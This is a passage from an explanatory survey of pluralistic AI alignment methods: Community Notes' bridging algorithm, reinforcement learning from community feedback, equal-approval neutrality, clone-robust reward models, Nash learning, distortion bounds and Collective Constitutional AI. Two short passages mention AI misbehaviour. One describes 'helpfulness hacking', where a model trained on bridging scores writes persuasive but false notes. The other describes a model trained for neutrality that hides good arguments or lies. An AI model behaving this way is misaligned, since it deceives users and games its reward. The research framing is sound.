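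Other critics question the goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe (2025) argues that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus, and Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the choice of training data, objective and voting rule builds in a particular idea of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement instead of expressing a single view, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the group's views.

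### From a statement to a model's behaviour

That reply creates a difficulty for alignment, because a fair description of a disagreement is useful to a citizens' assembly but doesn't settle what a chatbot should do. Everyone in the D/M/S example could endorse the statement that answers should be as long as the question requires, and the developer still wouldn't know whether the chatbot should return D, M or S.

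A developer could ask for a more specific statement, such as a rule about length, or hold the simulated election over the chatbot's actual responses. If the only responses were D, M and S, D would win that election again. More specific statements also give people more to disagree about, so approval of a general statement is a poor predictor of approval of the behaviour that follows from it.

Halpern and colleagues warn that even when a reward model combines preferences well, a policy trained on it may not. Bakker, Tessler, Fish and their colleagues measure whether people endorse a statement, but not whether those people would approve of a chatbot trained to follow it.

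## Ranking by agreement across opposed groups (Community Notes)

The Habermas Machine's vote elects D because more people love D than love S. *Bridging-based ranking* instead favors options that appeal to people who usually disagree. Its largest deployment is Community Notes, the system that decides which fact-checks appear under posts on X (formerly Twitter). More than a million people have rated notes there and X publishes the ratings, so the method has an unusually long public record.

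Twitter launched Community Notes in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that correct a misleading post or add context, and rate each other's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. At first, a note needed 84% of its raters to find it helpful. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that contributors tended to approve notes from their own political side and reject notes from the other, which left the 84% rule open to partisan coordination. Twitter switched to a bridging algorithm in February 2022. Meta's *Community Notes* page describes a similar feature on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

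### The score left after viewpoint

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the algorithm. A helpful rating now counts as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. The model predicts the rating that person $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is an overall mean, $i_u$ is how generous the rater is, and $i_n$ is how helpful people find the note whatever their viewpoint. The factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a line. Their product raises the prediction when both are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The model learns these positions from who agrees with whom, without any data on people's politics, and the positions closely follow the left–right divide.

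LoRe uses similar products to predict what each user will like. Community Notes estimates the product in order to set it aside, and judges the note by $i_n$ alone. The fit minimizes

$$\sum_{(u,n)}(r_{un}-\hat r_{un})^2+0.15\Big(\mu^2+\sum_u i_u^2+\sum_n i_n^2\Big)+0.03\Big(\sum_u f_u^2+\sum_n f_n^2\Big).$$

The penalty on $i_n$ is five times the penalty on the factors, so when viewpoint and general helpfulness could both explain a note's ratings, the model attributes the ratings mostly to viewpoint. A note appears under the post if $i_n$ is at least 0.40. X has since added conditions, such as a limit of 0.5 on the size of $f_n$. In practice, a note also needs about ten ratings.

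Suppose there are two camps, with $f_u=1$ and $f_u=-1$, and $\mu+i_u=0.3$ for everybody. The table compares three notes.

| Note | Raters from each camp | Average rating in each camp | Overall average | Note effect $i_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 90 / 10 | 1 / 0 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| Liked by both camps | 50 / 50 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Rated by one camp only | 20 / 0 | 1 / none | 1 | 0.12 |

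If every rating is either helpful or unhelpful, the old 84% rule would publish the partisan note and the note that only one camp rated, but not the note that both camps liked. The bridging rule would publish only the note that both camps liked. When both camps have rated a note, $i_n$ is roughly the midpoint of their two averages, minus 0.3, however many raters each camp has. When only one camp has rated it, the data don't distinguish helpfulness from viewpoint, and the penalties assign five sixths of that camp's enthusiasm to viewpoint.

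With each user's utility as the rating, the midpoints in the D/M/S example are 0.5 for D, 0.7 for M and 0.5 for S, so M wins. But the rule is not egalitarian in the way MaxMin-RLHF is. A response worth 1 to one camp and 0.5 to the other would have a midpoint of 0.75 and beat M, although it leaves one camp worse off than M does. M also wins only because the ratings partly reflect how strongly users feel. If everyone marked M as somewhat helpful, all three responses would tie at 0.5.

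The smaller camp's protection depends on zero lying midway between the camps, which the prediction formula doesn't guarantee. If every rater is moved the same distance along the line, the note effects can be adjusted to keep all the predictions unchanged, so only the penalties determine where zero falls. If zero fell at the average rater's position, the note effects would rank responses by their average utility in the whole population. M would still win with a 60–40 split, but D would win with an 80–20 split.

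### Approval across parties and effects on sharing

Wojcik and colleagues tested the algorithm by surveying Twitter users who were not contributors. In December 2021, 71% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans found notes chosen by the 84% rule at least somewhat helpful. For notes chosen by bridging, the figures were 75% and 47%. Bridging probably narrowed the gap between the parties, but the gain among Republicans is uncertain because the margin of error on the 47% was 12 points. In April 2022, 78% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans approved of the notes chosen by the final version, which still left a gap of 30 points.

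Respondents in the April survey who saw a note were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post, and the effect did not differ significantly between the parties. In a randomized trial on Twitter, people who could see the notes on posts were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet those posts.

Later studies measured how notes affect the spread of posts. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) found that reposts fell by 61.2% after a note appeared, relative to similar posts without one. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) used a different method and estimated the drop at 46.1%. When reposts made before the note appeared are included, the reductions were only 14.9% and 11.6%.

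Notes have little effect on total reposts because they arrive late. In Chuai and colleagues' data, the median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, and the mean delay was 62.9 hours. Half of the reposts in a post's first 36 hours came within about 6 hours. The researchers estimate that showing every note two hours after the post would have cut total reposts by 52.3%. Some of the delay comes from finding and writing up the evidence, but the rule adds to it by requiring ratings from people with different viewpoints before a note is shown.

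The rule change may also have affected how people rate. Bertani and colleagues compared the months before and after the switch, which Twitter had announced to contributors in a banner. Contributors divided less cleanly into two opposing blocs afterwards, although the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. The pattern also held among people who contributed in both periods. This is consistent with raters adapting to a rule that rewards agreement across blocs, but the study can't rule out other changes on the platform as the cause. Ten evaluators gave higher average scores to notes from the later period, though the difference was not statistically significant.

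### Notes that never appear

Most proposed notes never reach the threshold. Slaughter and colleagues tracked 40,078 posts with a proposed note in 2023, and only 16.9% of them displayed one. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found in *Two Fault Lines* that X had published 10.85% of 2.3 million notes. Some of the unpublished notes were surely wrong or unnecessary, so the low rate does not by itself show that the system is failing. The differences between topics are more worrying. X published 27.2% of notes on scams and fraud, but only 7.4% on elections, 6.7% on immigration and 6.3% on Israel and Gaza.

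In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) reach a similar conclusion from data on 13 countries. The algorithm identifies the main political divide in these countries and selects notes with support across it. Because it requires this support, it more often leaves polarizing posts without notes, including posts about recent elections in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Wojcik and colleagues had themselves warned that, in an extreme case, the system might work well only on trivial topics.

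The rule also needs the two camps to rate the same notes. Notes in Greek had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published only 7.76% of the Greek notes. After adjusting for the number of ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos put the Greek rate at 11.68%, slightly above the overall rate, so the low Greek rate was mainly due to a shortage of raters rather than a lack of agreement.

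### A second line of division

Community Notes represents each person's viewpoint with a single number. Wojcik and colleagues chose one dimension because they had little data in 2022, and they expected to add more later. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one was still enough by refitting the basic model to 212.9 million ratings. A second dimension captured a real pattern in the ratings, reducing the typical prediction error on ratings the model had not seen from 0.309 to 0.290. A third reduced it only to 0.289.

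They interpret the second dimension as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine lie furthest along it. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided the left from the right, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

Adding the second dimension to the model would not get these notes published, because their note effects are low with or without it. It would change the explanation for why they go unpublished. The current model treats them as weakly polarized and not very helpful, but one side of a different dispute finds them helpful. X would still have to choose between requiring agreement across both divides, which would block more notes, and accepting agreement across either one. A developer who applied bridging to a chatbot would face the same choice,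 with users who may disagree along many more lines.

### Correct minorities and coordinated groups

In the two-camp example, if one camp gives a note an average of 1, the other must give it an average of at least 0.4 for the note to appear. A correct note can fail just because it contradicts something one camp believes. The method also does not protect a minority spread evenly across both camps. If a fifth of each camp are specialists who recognize that a note is right, and everyone else rejects it, the note effect is −0.1.

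*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which 97% of published notes about COVID-19 vaccines were judged entirely accurate. The rule's main drawback is that it keeps other accurate notes from being seen outside the contributor program.

After a first round of scoring, the original algorithm further disadvantages dissenters by dropping raters whose early ratings match the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time. It then scores the notes again without them. This filter and a similar test for note authors removed about half of the raters in the 2022 data. The filter is meant to keep out careless and malicious raters, but it can't distinguish them from people who are often right when most others are wrong. Alimohammadi and colleagues (2026), as described by Andreou and Sirivianos, argue that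 the system pushes minority raters toward the majority view, and propose weighting people by their reliability instead of their agreement with others.

Bridging makes some kinds of manipulation harder, since a party can't publish a note just by sending more of its supporters to rate it. But it gives a lot of influence to the few people who rate a note from the other side. Suppose ten accounts build a history of rating like the smaller group in the partisan example, then all mark the partisan note as helpful. That group's average rises from 0 to 0.5, and the note effect rises from 0.20 to 0.45, enough to publish it. Andreou and Sirivianos also describe simulations by Truong and colleagues (2025), in which small coordinated groups could control which notes appeared. The simulations show that the algorithm is vulnerable, but they don't measure how often anyone exploits it on X.

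### Training a model on community ratings

In *'Generative CI' through Collective Response Systems*, Ovadya (2023) describes systems in which participants both propose options and vote on them, and suggests that such systems could help govern powerful AI. His examples are Polis and Remesh, two tools for large online consultations. Community Notes works the same way, since its contributors both write and rate the notes.

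Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose using the bridging score to train a language model. Their method, *reinforcement learning from community feedback*, has three steps:

1. Train a reward model to predict how raters with different viewpoints would rate a note.
2. Combine the predicted ratings to estimate the note effect $i_n$.
3. Train the language model to write notes with a high estimated $i_n$.

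An ordinary reward model trained on the ratings in the table would favour the partisan note over the one liked by both camps, because most of its raters approved of it. With $i_n$ as the reward, the partisan note would get 0.20 and the note liked by both camps would get 0.50, so training would favour the second. The same calculation could score a chatbot's answers, but many people would have to rate overlapping sets of answers, and the data would have to include who gave each rating.

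Li and colleagues warn that a model trained this way might learn to write persuasive notes that are false, a problem they call "helpfulness hacking". It might also settle into a bland style that offends nobody, so they suggest rewarding novelty as well. And it could produce more notes than volunteers have time to rate. They would let both people and language models write notes, but leave the final ratings to people.

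X has allowed AI programs to propose notes since September 2025. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran one for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones on a scale from 0 to 1. For right-leaning raters, the difference was only about 0.01.

X published 13.07% of the AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this largely to timing. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes tended to arrive later and receive fewer ratings. When a note has few ratings, the penalty keeps its score close to zero. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18.

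Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, report much larger effects from their own program, the Community Writer. One of its models is a version of Grok, X's chatbot, trained further on Community Notes data to write notes that people will find helpful. In June 2026 the program wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X published, while using only 22% of the ratings. By September, X was publishing 86% more notes per day, from people and AI combined, than before AI writers were introduced.

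The program needs fewer ratings partly because it is selective. It predicts which posts are likely to end up with a published note, rejects weak drafts, and deletes some notes after as few as three bad ratings. This reduces the burden on volunteers, but it also creates an incentive to avoid the contested posts that bridging already handles badly. Human writers still matter, since 30% of posts with a published note had no AI proposal. The figures measure approval, not accuracy, so they can't show whether the program has learned helpfulness hacking.

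People can also help revise AI drafts. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a feature introduced in February 2026 in which Grok drafts a note and contributors improve it through ratings and written suggestions, similar to how critiques improve statements in the Habermas Machine.

### Equal approval from each side

A chatbot also has to answer political questions on which the two sides will never agree. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard called *maximum equal approval*. As many people as possible on each side should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who say so should be the same on every side. A developer could measure this by surveying people on each side about several possible answers.

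Under maximum equal approval, which amounts to a test of Overton pluralism, an answer may persuade people as long as each side considers its own position fairly represented. People don't have to agree with the answer, so the standard can work on topics where a bridging rule based on agreement would leave nothing to publish. Stray rejects the simpler idea that a neutral chatbot should never change anyone's mind, because a model trained to have no effect on how people vote might hide good arguments or even lie to stop people changing their views.

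Requiring equal approval percentages from each side can conflict with seeking high approval. Suppose 70% of each side approves of one answer, while 90% of one side and 75% of the other approve of a second. Strict equality selects the first answer, although more people on each side approve of the second. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously, which would select the second. That version applies the egalitarian social welfare function to the sides of a debate, and it seems the better rule.

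Somebody must still decide which groups count as sides. A small group that rejects well-established facts could count as one and withhold approval until the answer treats its claims as equally credible. The standard also doesn't settle whether a chatbot should carry out or refuse a request, just as a group statement that only describes a disagreement doesn't.

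## A policy trained on majority preferences without a reward model (Nash learning)

Community Notes and maximum equal approval both limit what a simple majority can decide. *Nash learning from human feedback* keeps majority rule but removes the reward model. It trains the policy until people prefer its responses to those of any other policy at least half the time.

Giving each response a single score causes problems even when everyone's vote counts equally. Near-duplicate responses can change the scores, the fitted scores can reverse a preference that everyone shares, and no set of scores can represent a cycle in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

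### Counting the same answer twice

A language model that answers the same question many times often gives the same answer in different words. Voting theorists call such near-identical options *clones*. Clones can affect a Bradley–Terry fit because it ranks responses by Borda score, which depends on the alternatives each response is compared with.

Suppose 60% of users still rank the responses D, M, S, but the other 40% now divide into 15% who rank them M, S, D and 25% who rank them S, M, D. D wins 60% of its comparisons. M beats D 40% of the time and S 75% of the time, for a Borda score of 0.575, so D gets the highest reward. Now suppose the data contain two wordings of S, and people choose between them at random. D still wins 60% of the time, but M beats both versions of S 75% of the time, so its score rises to 0.633. M now gets the highest reward, although nobody's preferences have changed.

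Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard fit has this weakness and propose a weighted version. They represent each response as a point in space. The weight $w(y)$ is the share of the space that lies closer to $y$ than to any other response in the data, and the loss becomes

$$-\sum_{y,y'} w(y)\,w(y')\,P(y\succ y')\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2,$$

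where the last term discourages very large rewards. With three responses at corners of a square, for example, the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a clone close to the third corner changes the first two weights only to 0.34 and 0.24, while the clone and the original share the rest. If D, M and S start with equal weights in the example above, the two wordings of S split one weight between them and D comes out on top again.

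To test the method, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and simulate three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard fit, adding clones moved the highest average reward from romance to art, while the weighted rewards hardly changed. The test used one prompt and deliberately unbalanced data, and they say it doesn't show how common the problem is.

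Halpern and colleagues point out that the repair also depends on how the developer measures similarity. If the chosen measure rates "take the medicine" as similar to "don't take the medicine", the weighted fit will treat two opposite answers as copies.

### Overruling everyone

If each response can have any score, the Bradley–Terry fit always gives a higher score to a response that everyone prefers to another. Real reward models calculate all their scores from the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that fitting this model with the Bradley–Terry loss, or many similar losses, can give the response that everyone prefers a lower reward than the alternative.

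Their construction fits the D/M/S example. Suppose the features are length and use of sources, both measured relative to S. The 60% give length a weight of 1 and sources a weight of 4, while the 40% care only about brevity. Each response has a slightly shorter variant. The variants of D and M differ only in length, but the variant of S, called S′, also has slightly better sources.

| Response | Length | Sources | Fitted reward |
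|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 1 | 0.53 |
| M | 1 | 1 | 0.31 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | −0.02 |

Everyone prefers S′ to S, the 60% for its sources and the 40% for its brevity. But the fit, which uses all 15 pairs of the six responses, gives length a weight of 0.22 and sources only 0.09, so S′ scores lower than S. Length explains most of the votes between D, M and S. Giving sources enough weight to put S′ ahead would worsen the predictions for those votes more than it would improve the prediction for S′ and S, whose features differ only slightly.

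Ge and colleagues first try a loss that penalizes the reward model only for disagreeing with majorities. This recovers the majority's ranking whenever a linear reward can represent it. But they prove that every linear method based only on which side has the majority can still produce a ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference.

Their solution starts from each response's Copeland score, the number of other responses it beats by majority. The method considers only linear rewards that respect every unanimous preference. Among the responses that such a reward can rank first, it gives first place to the one with the highest Copeland score. It then fills second place in the same way, and so on. In the example, it returns the 60%'s ranking, with S′ above S. Ge and colleagues offer this as theory and didn't train a language model with it.

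Perfect unanimity is rare in a large population, and the reversal in the example concerns two nearly identical responses. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) argues that the condition matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles. A response that is more helpful, more honest and more harmless than another should get the higher reward. According to Halpern and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) showed that the failure extends beyond linear rewards to richer classes of reward model. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) studies what is lost by imposing unanimity and majority agreement anyway.

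### Majorities that go in a circle

Suppose three equally large groups rank three colours:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Red | Blue | Green |
| Group 2 | Green | Red | Blue |
| Group 3 | Blue | Green | Red |

If two thirds of people prefer red to blue, two thirds prefer blue to green, and two thirds prefer green to red, the majority preferences form a *Condorcet cycle*, even though each person's preferences are consistent. There is no Condorcet winner, and no set of scores can reproduce the cycle, because red would have to score higher than blue, blue higher than green, and green higher than red. The Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50–50 vote on every pair.

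*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if people's rankings are random, the chance of a cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Real preferences are far from random, since most people agree that a clear answer is better than gibberish. A cycle among poor responses is harmless if some other response beats them all. The paper cites evidence of cycles in real data, but a developer can't use the theorem to predict how often they will affect a chatbot's best answers.

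### Training against a rival

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes a prompt $x$ and two responses and predicts the probability $P(y\succ y'\mid x)$ that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$. They suggest starting with a language model that answers the question "which do you prefer?" and training it on human comparisons. Because the preference model doesn't need to score each response separately, it can represent cyclic preferences.

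The policy then plays a game against a rival policy. Each writes a response, and whichever response people prefer wins. The training objective is

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi'),$$

the policy with the best chance of winning against its toughest rival. Both players have the same options, so a policy can always guarantee itself at least 50%, and no policy can guarantee more, since it only ties against a copy of itself. When both players use $\pi^*$, neither can gain by switching. Game theorists call this a *Nash equilibrium*.

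For the three colours, the Nash policy returns each a third of the time. It wins exactly half of its comparisons against any rival. If it returned red half the time and the others a quarter each, a rival that always returned green would win 54% of the time.

Small changes in the population change the equilibrium only slightly. With groups of 34%, 33% and 33%, the equilibrium returns red 34%, blue 32% and green 34% of the time. Ordinary RLHF with a weak KL penalty would return red almost every time, because red now has a slightly higher Borda score. If the extra 1% moved from the first group to the third, RLHF would switch to blue. Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that Nash learning reflects diverse preferences better.

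The original D/M/S example has no cycle. D is the Condorcet winner, so any policy that sometimes returns something else loses to one that always returns D. Nash learning therefore returns D every time, as the Schulze method does.

In practice, each player also pays a KL penalty of strength $\tau$ for straying from the reference policy. The equilibrium then satisfies

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi^*)/\tau},$$

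where $P(y\succ\pi^*)$ is the chance that $y$ beats a response from $\pi^*$. With $\tau=0.1$ and an even reference policy, the equilibrium returns D 58%, M 25% and S 17% of the time. With $\tau=0.01$, it returns D more than 99.9% of the time. M appears in the first case only because the reference policy includes it, not because it is a good compromise.

### Self-play

A developer can't list every possible response and solve the game directly, so Munos and colleagues train the policy by repeated play. Each step of their algorithm, Nash-MD, works as follows:

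1. The current policy writes a response to a prompt.
2. An opponent writes another. The opponent is a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, $\pi'\propto\pi^{1-b}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,b}$.
3. The preference model estimates the chance that the first response wins.
4. The update makes the first response more likely if this chance is above one half and less likely if it is below, after subtracting the KL penalty.

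The policy plays against itself when $b=0$ and only against the model it started from when $b=1$. Pure self-play can cycle, moving from red to green to blue and back to red. Many older algorithms deal with this by averaging all the policies from the run, which would take too much memory with large language models. Munos and colleagues prove that in an idealized setting, Nash-MD's latest policy approaches the equilibrium without averaging, with a KL distance of at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$ after $T$ steps.

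They tested the method on summaries, using PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, as the judge. The table shows how often each version beat a policy trained with ordinary RLHF.

| Share of the starting model in the opponent ($b$) | Win rate against RLHF (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9 |
| 0.125 | 59.8 |
| 0.25 | 51.9 |
| 0.375 | 56.1 |
| 0.5 | 50.1 |
| 0.625 | 43.6 |
| 0.75 | 28.4 |
| 1 (starting model only) | 14.8 |

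The version with $b=0.125$ also beat every other policy in the study. RLHF did slightly better against the starting model, winning 99.0% of the time compared with 98.2% for $b=0.125$, so a policy's win rate against one weak opponent is a poor guide to how it will do against stronger ones.

The judge's preferences formed a small cycle. A variant that averaged past policies beat RLHF 51.0% of the time, RLHF beat self-play 51.1% of the time, and self-play beat the variant 51.2% of the time. Margins this small may be noise.

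These results don't show that Nash learning is better than RLHF. The 59.8% came from the best of a dozen versions, and the two methods used different learned models, which may have differed in quality. Munos and colleagues say they wanted to show how to implement the method, not to prove it superior, and that they didn't tune it heavily. The experiment also didn't involve groups with different preferences.

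### Maximal lotteries

The equilibrium is an old idea in voting theory, the *maximal lottery*, which Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965. It is a way of choosing at random among options such that no other option or random choice beats it on average. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that Nash learning without a KL penalty produces a maximal lottery if people with no preference choose at random.

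This connection brings some guarantees. A maximal lottery always returns the Condorcet winner if there is one. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for ranking three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, but maximal lotteries meet versions of these conditions adapted to random choice. A maximal lottery also never returns a response if everyone prefers another one to it, because moving probability to the better response would win more comparisons. A learned preference model can still mispredict which of the two people prefer, since its predictions also share parameters.

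Exact clones don't affect a maximal lottery, but near-clones can. If two different answers tie, and someone rewords one so that 50.1% of people prefer it to the other, the reworded answer can receive all the probability.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested these properties on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, by asking it for a favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons from each simulated population and trained one policy with ordinary RLHF and another with a self-play method.

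| Population | RLHF returns | Self-play returns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 people prefer blue to red; 2 prefer red to blue | Blue | Blue |
| The same people with green added: 3 rank blue, red, green; 2 rank red, green, blue | Red | Blue |
| The three-colour cycle | Green | Each colour about 33% of the time |

Adding green reversed RLHF's choice between red and blue, although nobody's preference between those two colours had changed. When the preferences formed a cycle, RLHF converged on green only because of chance variation in training. These results clearly demonstrate the theory, but one-word answers with known preferences are much easier to learn from than open-ended text.

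Maura-Rivero and colleagues count red as a failure in the second population because three of the five people put blue first. But red is nobody's last choice. With the utilities from D/M/S (1, 0.7 and 0), red's average utility is 0.82 and blue's is 0.6. Red has the higher average whenever a second choice is worth more than one-third as much as a first choice. Majority rule, which Nash learning follows, is a defensible standard, but here it leaves people worse off on average than the Borda rule does.

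### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare the methods by their worst cases. They assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a user prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(y)-u(y')))$. The number $\eta$ measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility. If $U(\pi)$ is the average utility of a policy across users, the *distortion* of a method is

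$$\max_{\text{populations}}\ \frac{\text{highest } U \text{ that any policy achieves}}{U(\text{policy the method returns})}.$$

A distortion of 2 means that the method always achieves at least half of the best possible average.

Comparisons alone don't contain enough information to reach a distortion of 1. Suppose people pick a response worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1% of the time, which gives $\eta\approx4.6$. Let 2.3% of users value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 97.7% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The first group almost always chooses A, and the rest choose against it slightly more than half the time, so every vote comes out at 50–50. A has 2.3 times the average utility of any other response, but the votes don't distinguish it, so a method choosing among many responses can only find A by luck.

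Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is about $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. Nash learning achieves exactly this bound. The proof is short. Let $L=1/4$, the slope of $\sigma$ at zero, and $\ell=(\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12)/\eta$, its average slope between 0 and $\eta$. Because $\sigma$ flattens out, any two policies satisfy

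$$P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tfrac12\ \le\ \eta\big(L\,U(\pi)-\ell\,U(\pi')\big).$$

Let $\pi$ be the Nash policy and $\pi'$ the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against any other policy, so the left side is at least zero. Therefore $U(\pi')/U(\pi)\le L/\ell$, which equals the bound above.

A single reward model without a KL penalty has a distortion of at least about $\eta$ for large $\eta$. Its distortion is at most the square of the Nash bound, so the upper limit is of order $\eta^2$. At $\eta\approx4.6$, Nash learning has a distortion of 2.34, so it guarantees at least 43% of the best possible average. The upper limit for the single reward model is 5.5, which guarantees only 18%.

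A limit on how far the policy can move from the reference policy makes the difference between Nash learning and RLHF much larger. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee relative to the best policy within the limit, but the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with $\eta$. This can happen when annotators mostly compare two responses, A and B, with a popular third response that the reference policy almost never gives. The reward model learns how A and B each do against the third response, and may rank A and B in the wrong order. The limit keeps the policy from moving to the third response, so it has to choose between A and B using that ranking.

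This case depends on comparing responses that the policy rarely produces. Developers can instead collect comparisons of the policy's own responses, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do with that data. Distortion also describes the worst-case population rather than a typical one. In D/M/S, both methods return D and lose little. In the population with blue, red and green, the single reward model does better.

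Asking each person for a second comparison doesn't improve the guarantee for Nash learning, which uses only the share of people who prefer each response.

### A steady majority wins every time

Nash learning can leave a large minority with no influence, even though it returns a mixture of responses when majority preferences form a cycle. Without a KL penalty, it always returns the Condorcet winner if there is one, however narrow the majority. If the same 51% of users agree on every prompt, they always get their first choice, even if it is the last choice of the other 49%.

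The proportions in the mixture don't match the sizes of the groups either, and the mixture doesn't protect the worst-off group, as MaxMin-RLHF is designed to. In the D/M/S example, the 40% group never gets S or M.

Majority rule can work out fairly over many prompts if people who are in the minority on one question are in the majority on the next. But a group with unusual views on most subjects will usually be outvoted, and feeling more strongly doesn't help it because comparisons don't record strength of preference. Chakraborty and colleagues' simulated minorities would therefore still lose to a larger group with opposite preferences.

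A good guarantee for average utility doesn't solve this, because the average can be high even when a group is served badly. Gölz and colleagues call a high average necessary but not sufficient, and leave measuring fairness to future work. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies distortion for separate groups.

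## Public agreement on written principles (Collective Constitutional AI)

Nash learning relies on votes between pairs of responses. Another approach asks people which general rules a model should follow, then trains the model on the rules they agree on. One rule covers many prompts, and anyone can read it and object to it, which is much harder with a reward model.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attempt to train a language model on principles chosen by the public. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans what rules a model should follow, then trained one on the resulting principles. The researchers believe it was the first language model trained on principles from a public process of this kind.

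The project built on Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. A language model reads a prompt, two responses and a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and picks one response. Its choices then train a reward model, as human comparisons do in RLHF. The list of principles is called the constitution. The project used the language model's choices to train for harmlessness, and still used human comparisons to train for helpfulness.

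### Statements and votes

A survey company recruited 1,002 people to match the US adult population in age, gender, income and region, but the researchers could not balance the sample by race with its tools. Participants had to have both read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family in recent months. Huang and colleagues assumed this would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But this requirement is stricter than having heard of ChatGPT, so the sample represents Americans who were already following the subject.

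Participants used Polis, an online consultation tool, to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how an AI should behave. After 30 votes, they could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training could not satisfy, such as for an AI that reports crimes. The remaining 275 statements received votes from at most 139 participants each on average, or about one in seven.

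The researchers had also written 21 example statements to start the process, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. They thought these probably made no material difference to the result. Yet several went into the public constitution almost word for word, including two rules from Anthropic's constitution, one against threatening behaviour and one against endorsing torture, slavery or cruelty.

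### Agreement in both groups

To choose among the statements, the researchers used a measure called *group-aware consensus* (GAC). Polis places participants on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, then uses a clustering algorithm to divide them into opinion groups. Here it found two, with 708 and 386 members. (These add up to 1,094, which is more than the reported number of participants.) The score of a statement $s$ is the product of the groups' estimated rates of agreement:

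$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s).$$

The table shows how this differs from counting votes. A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to get into the constitution.

| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone together | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 97% | 72% | 88% | 0.70 |
| Second | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

The first statement fails even though it has more supporters than the second, which passes. As in Community Notes, the smaller group's view counts as much as the larger group's. In the D/M/S example, if people approve of their first and second choices, M scores 1 and the other two responses score 0.

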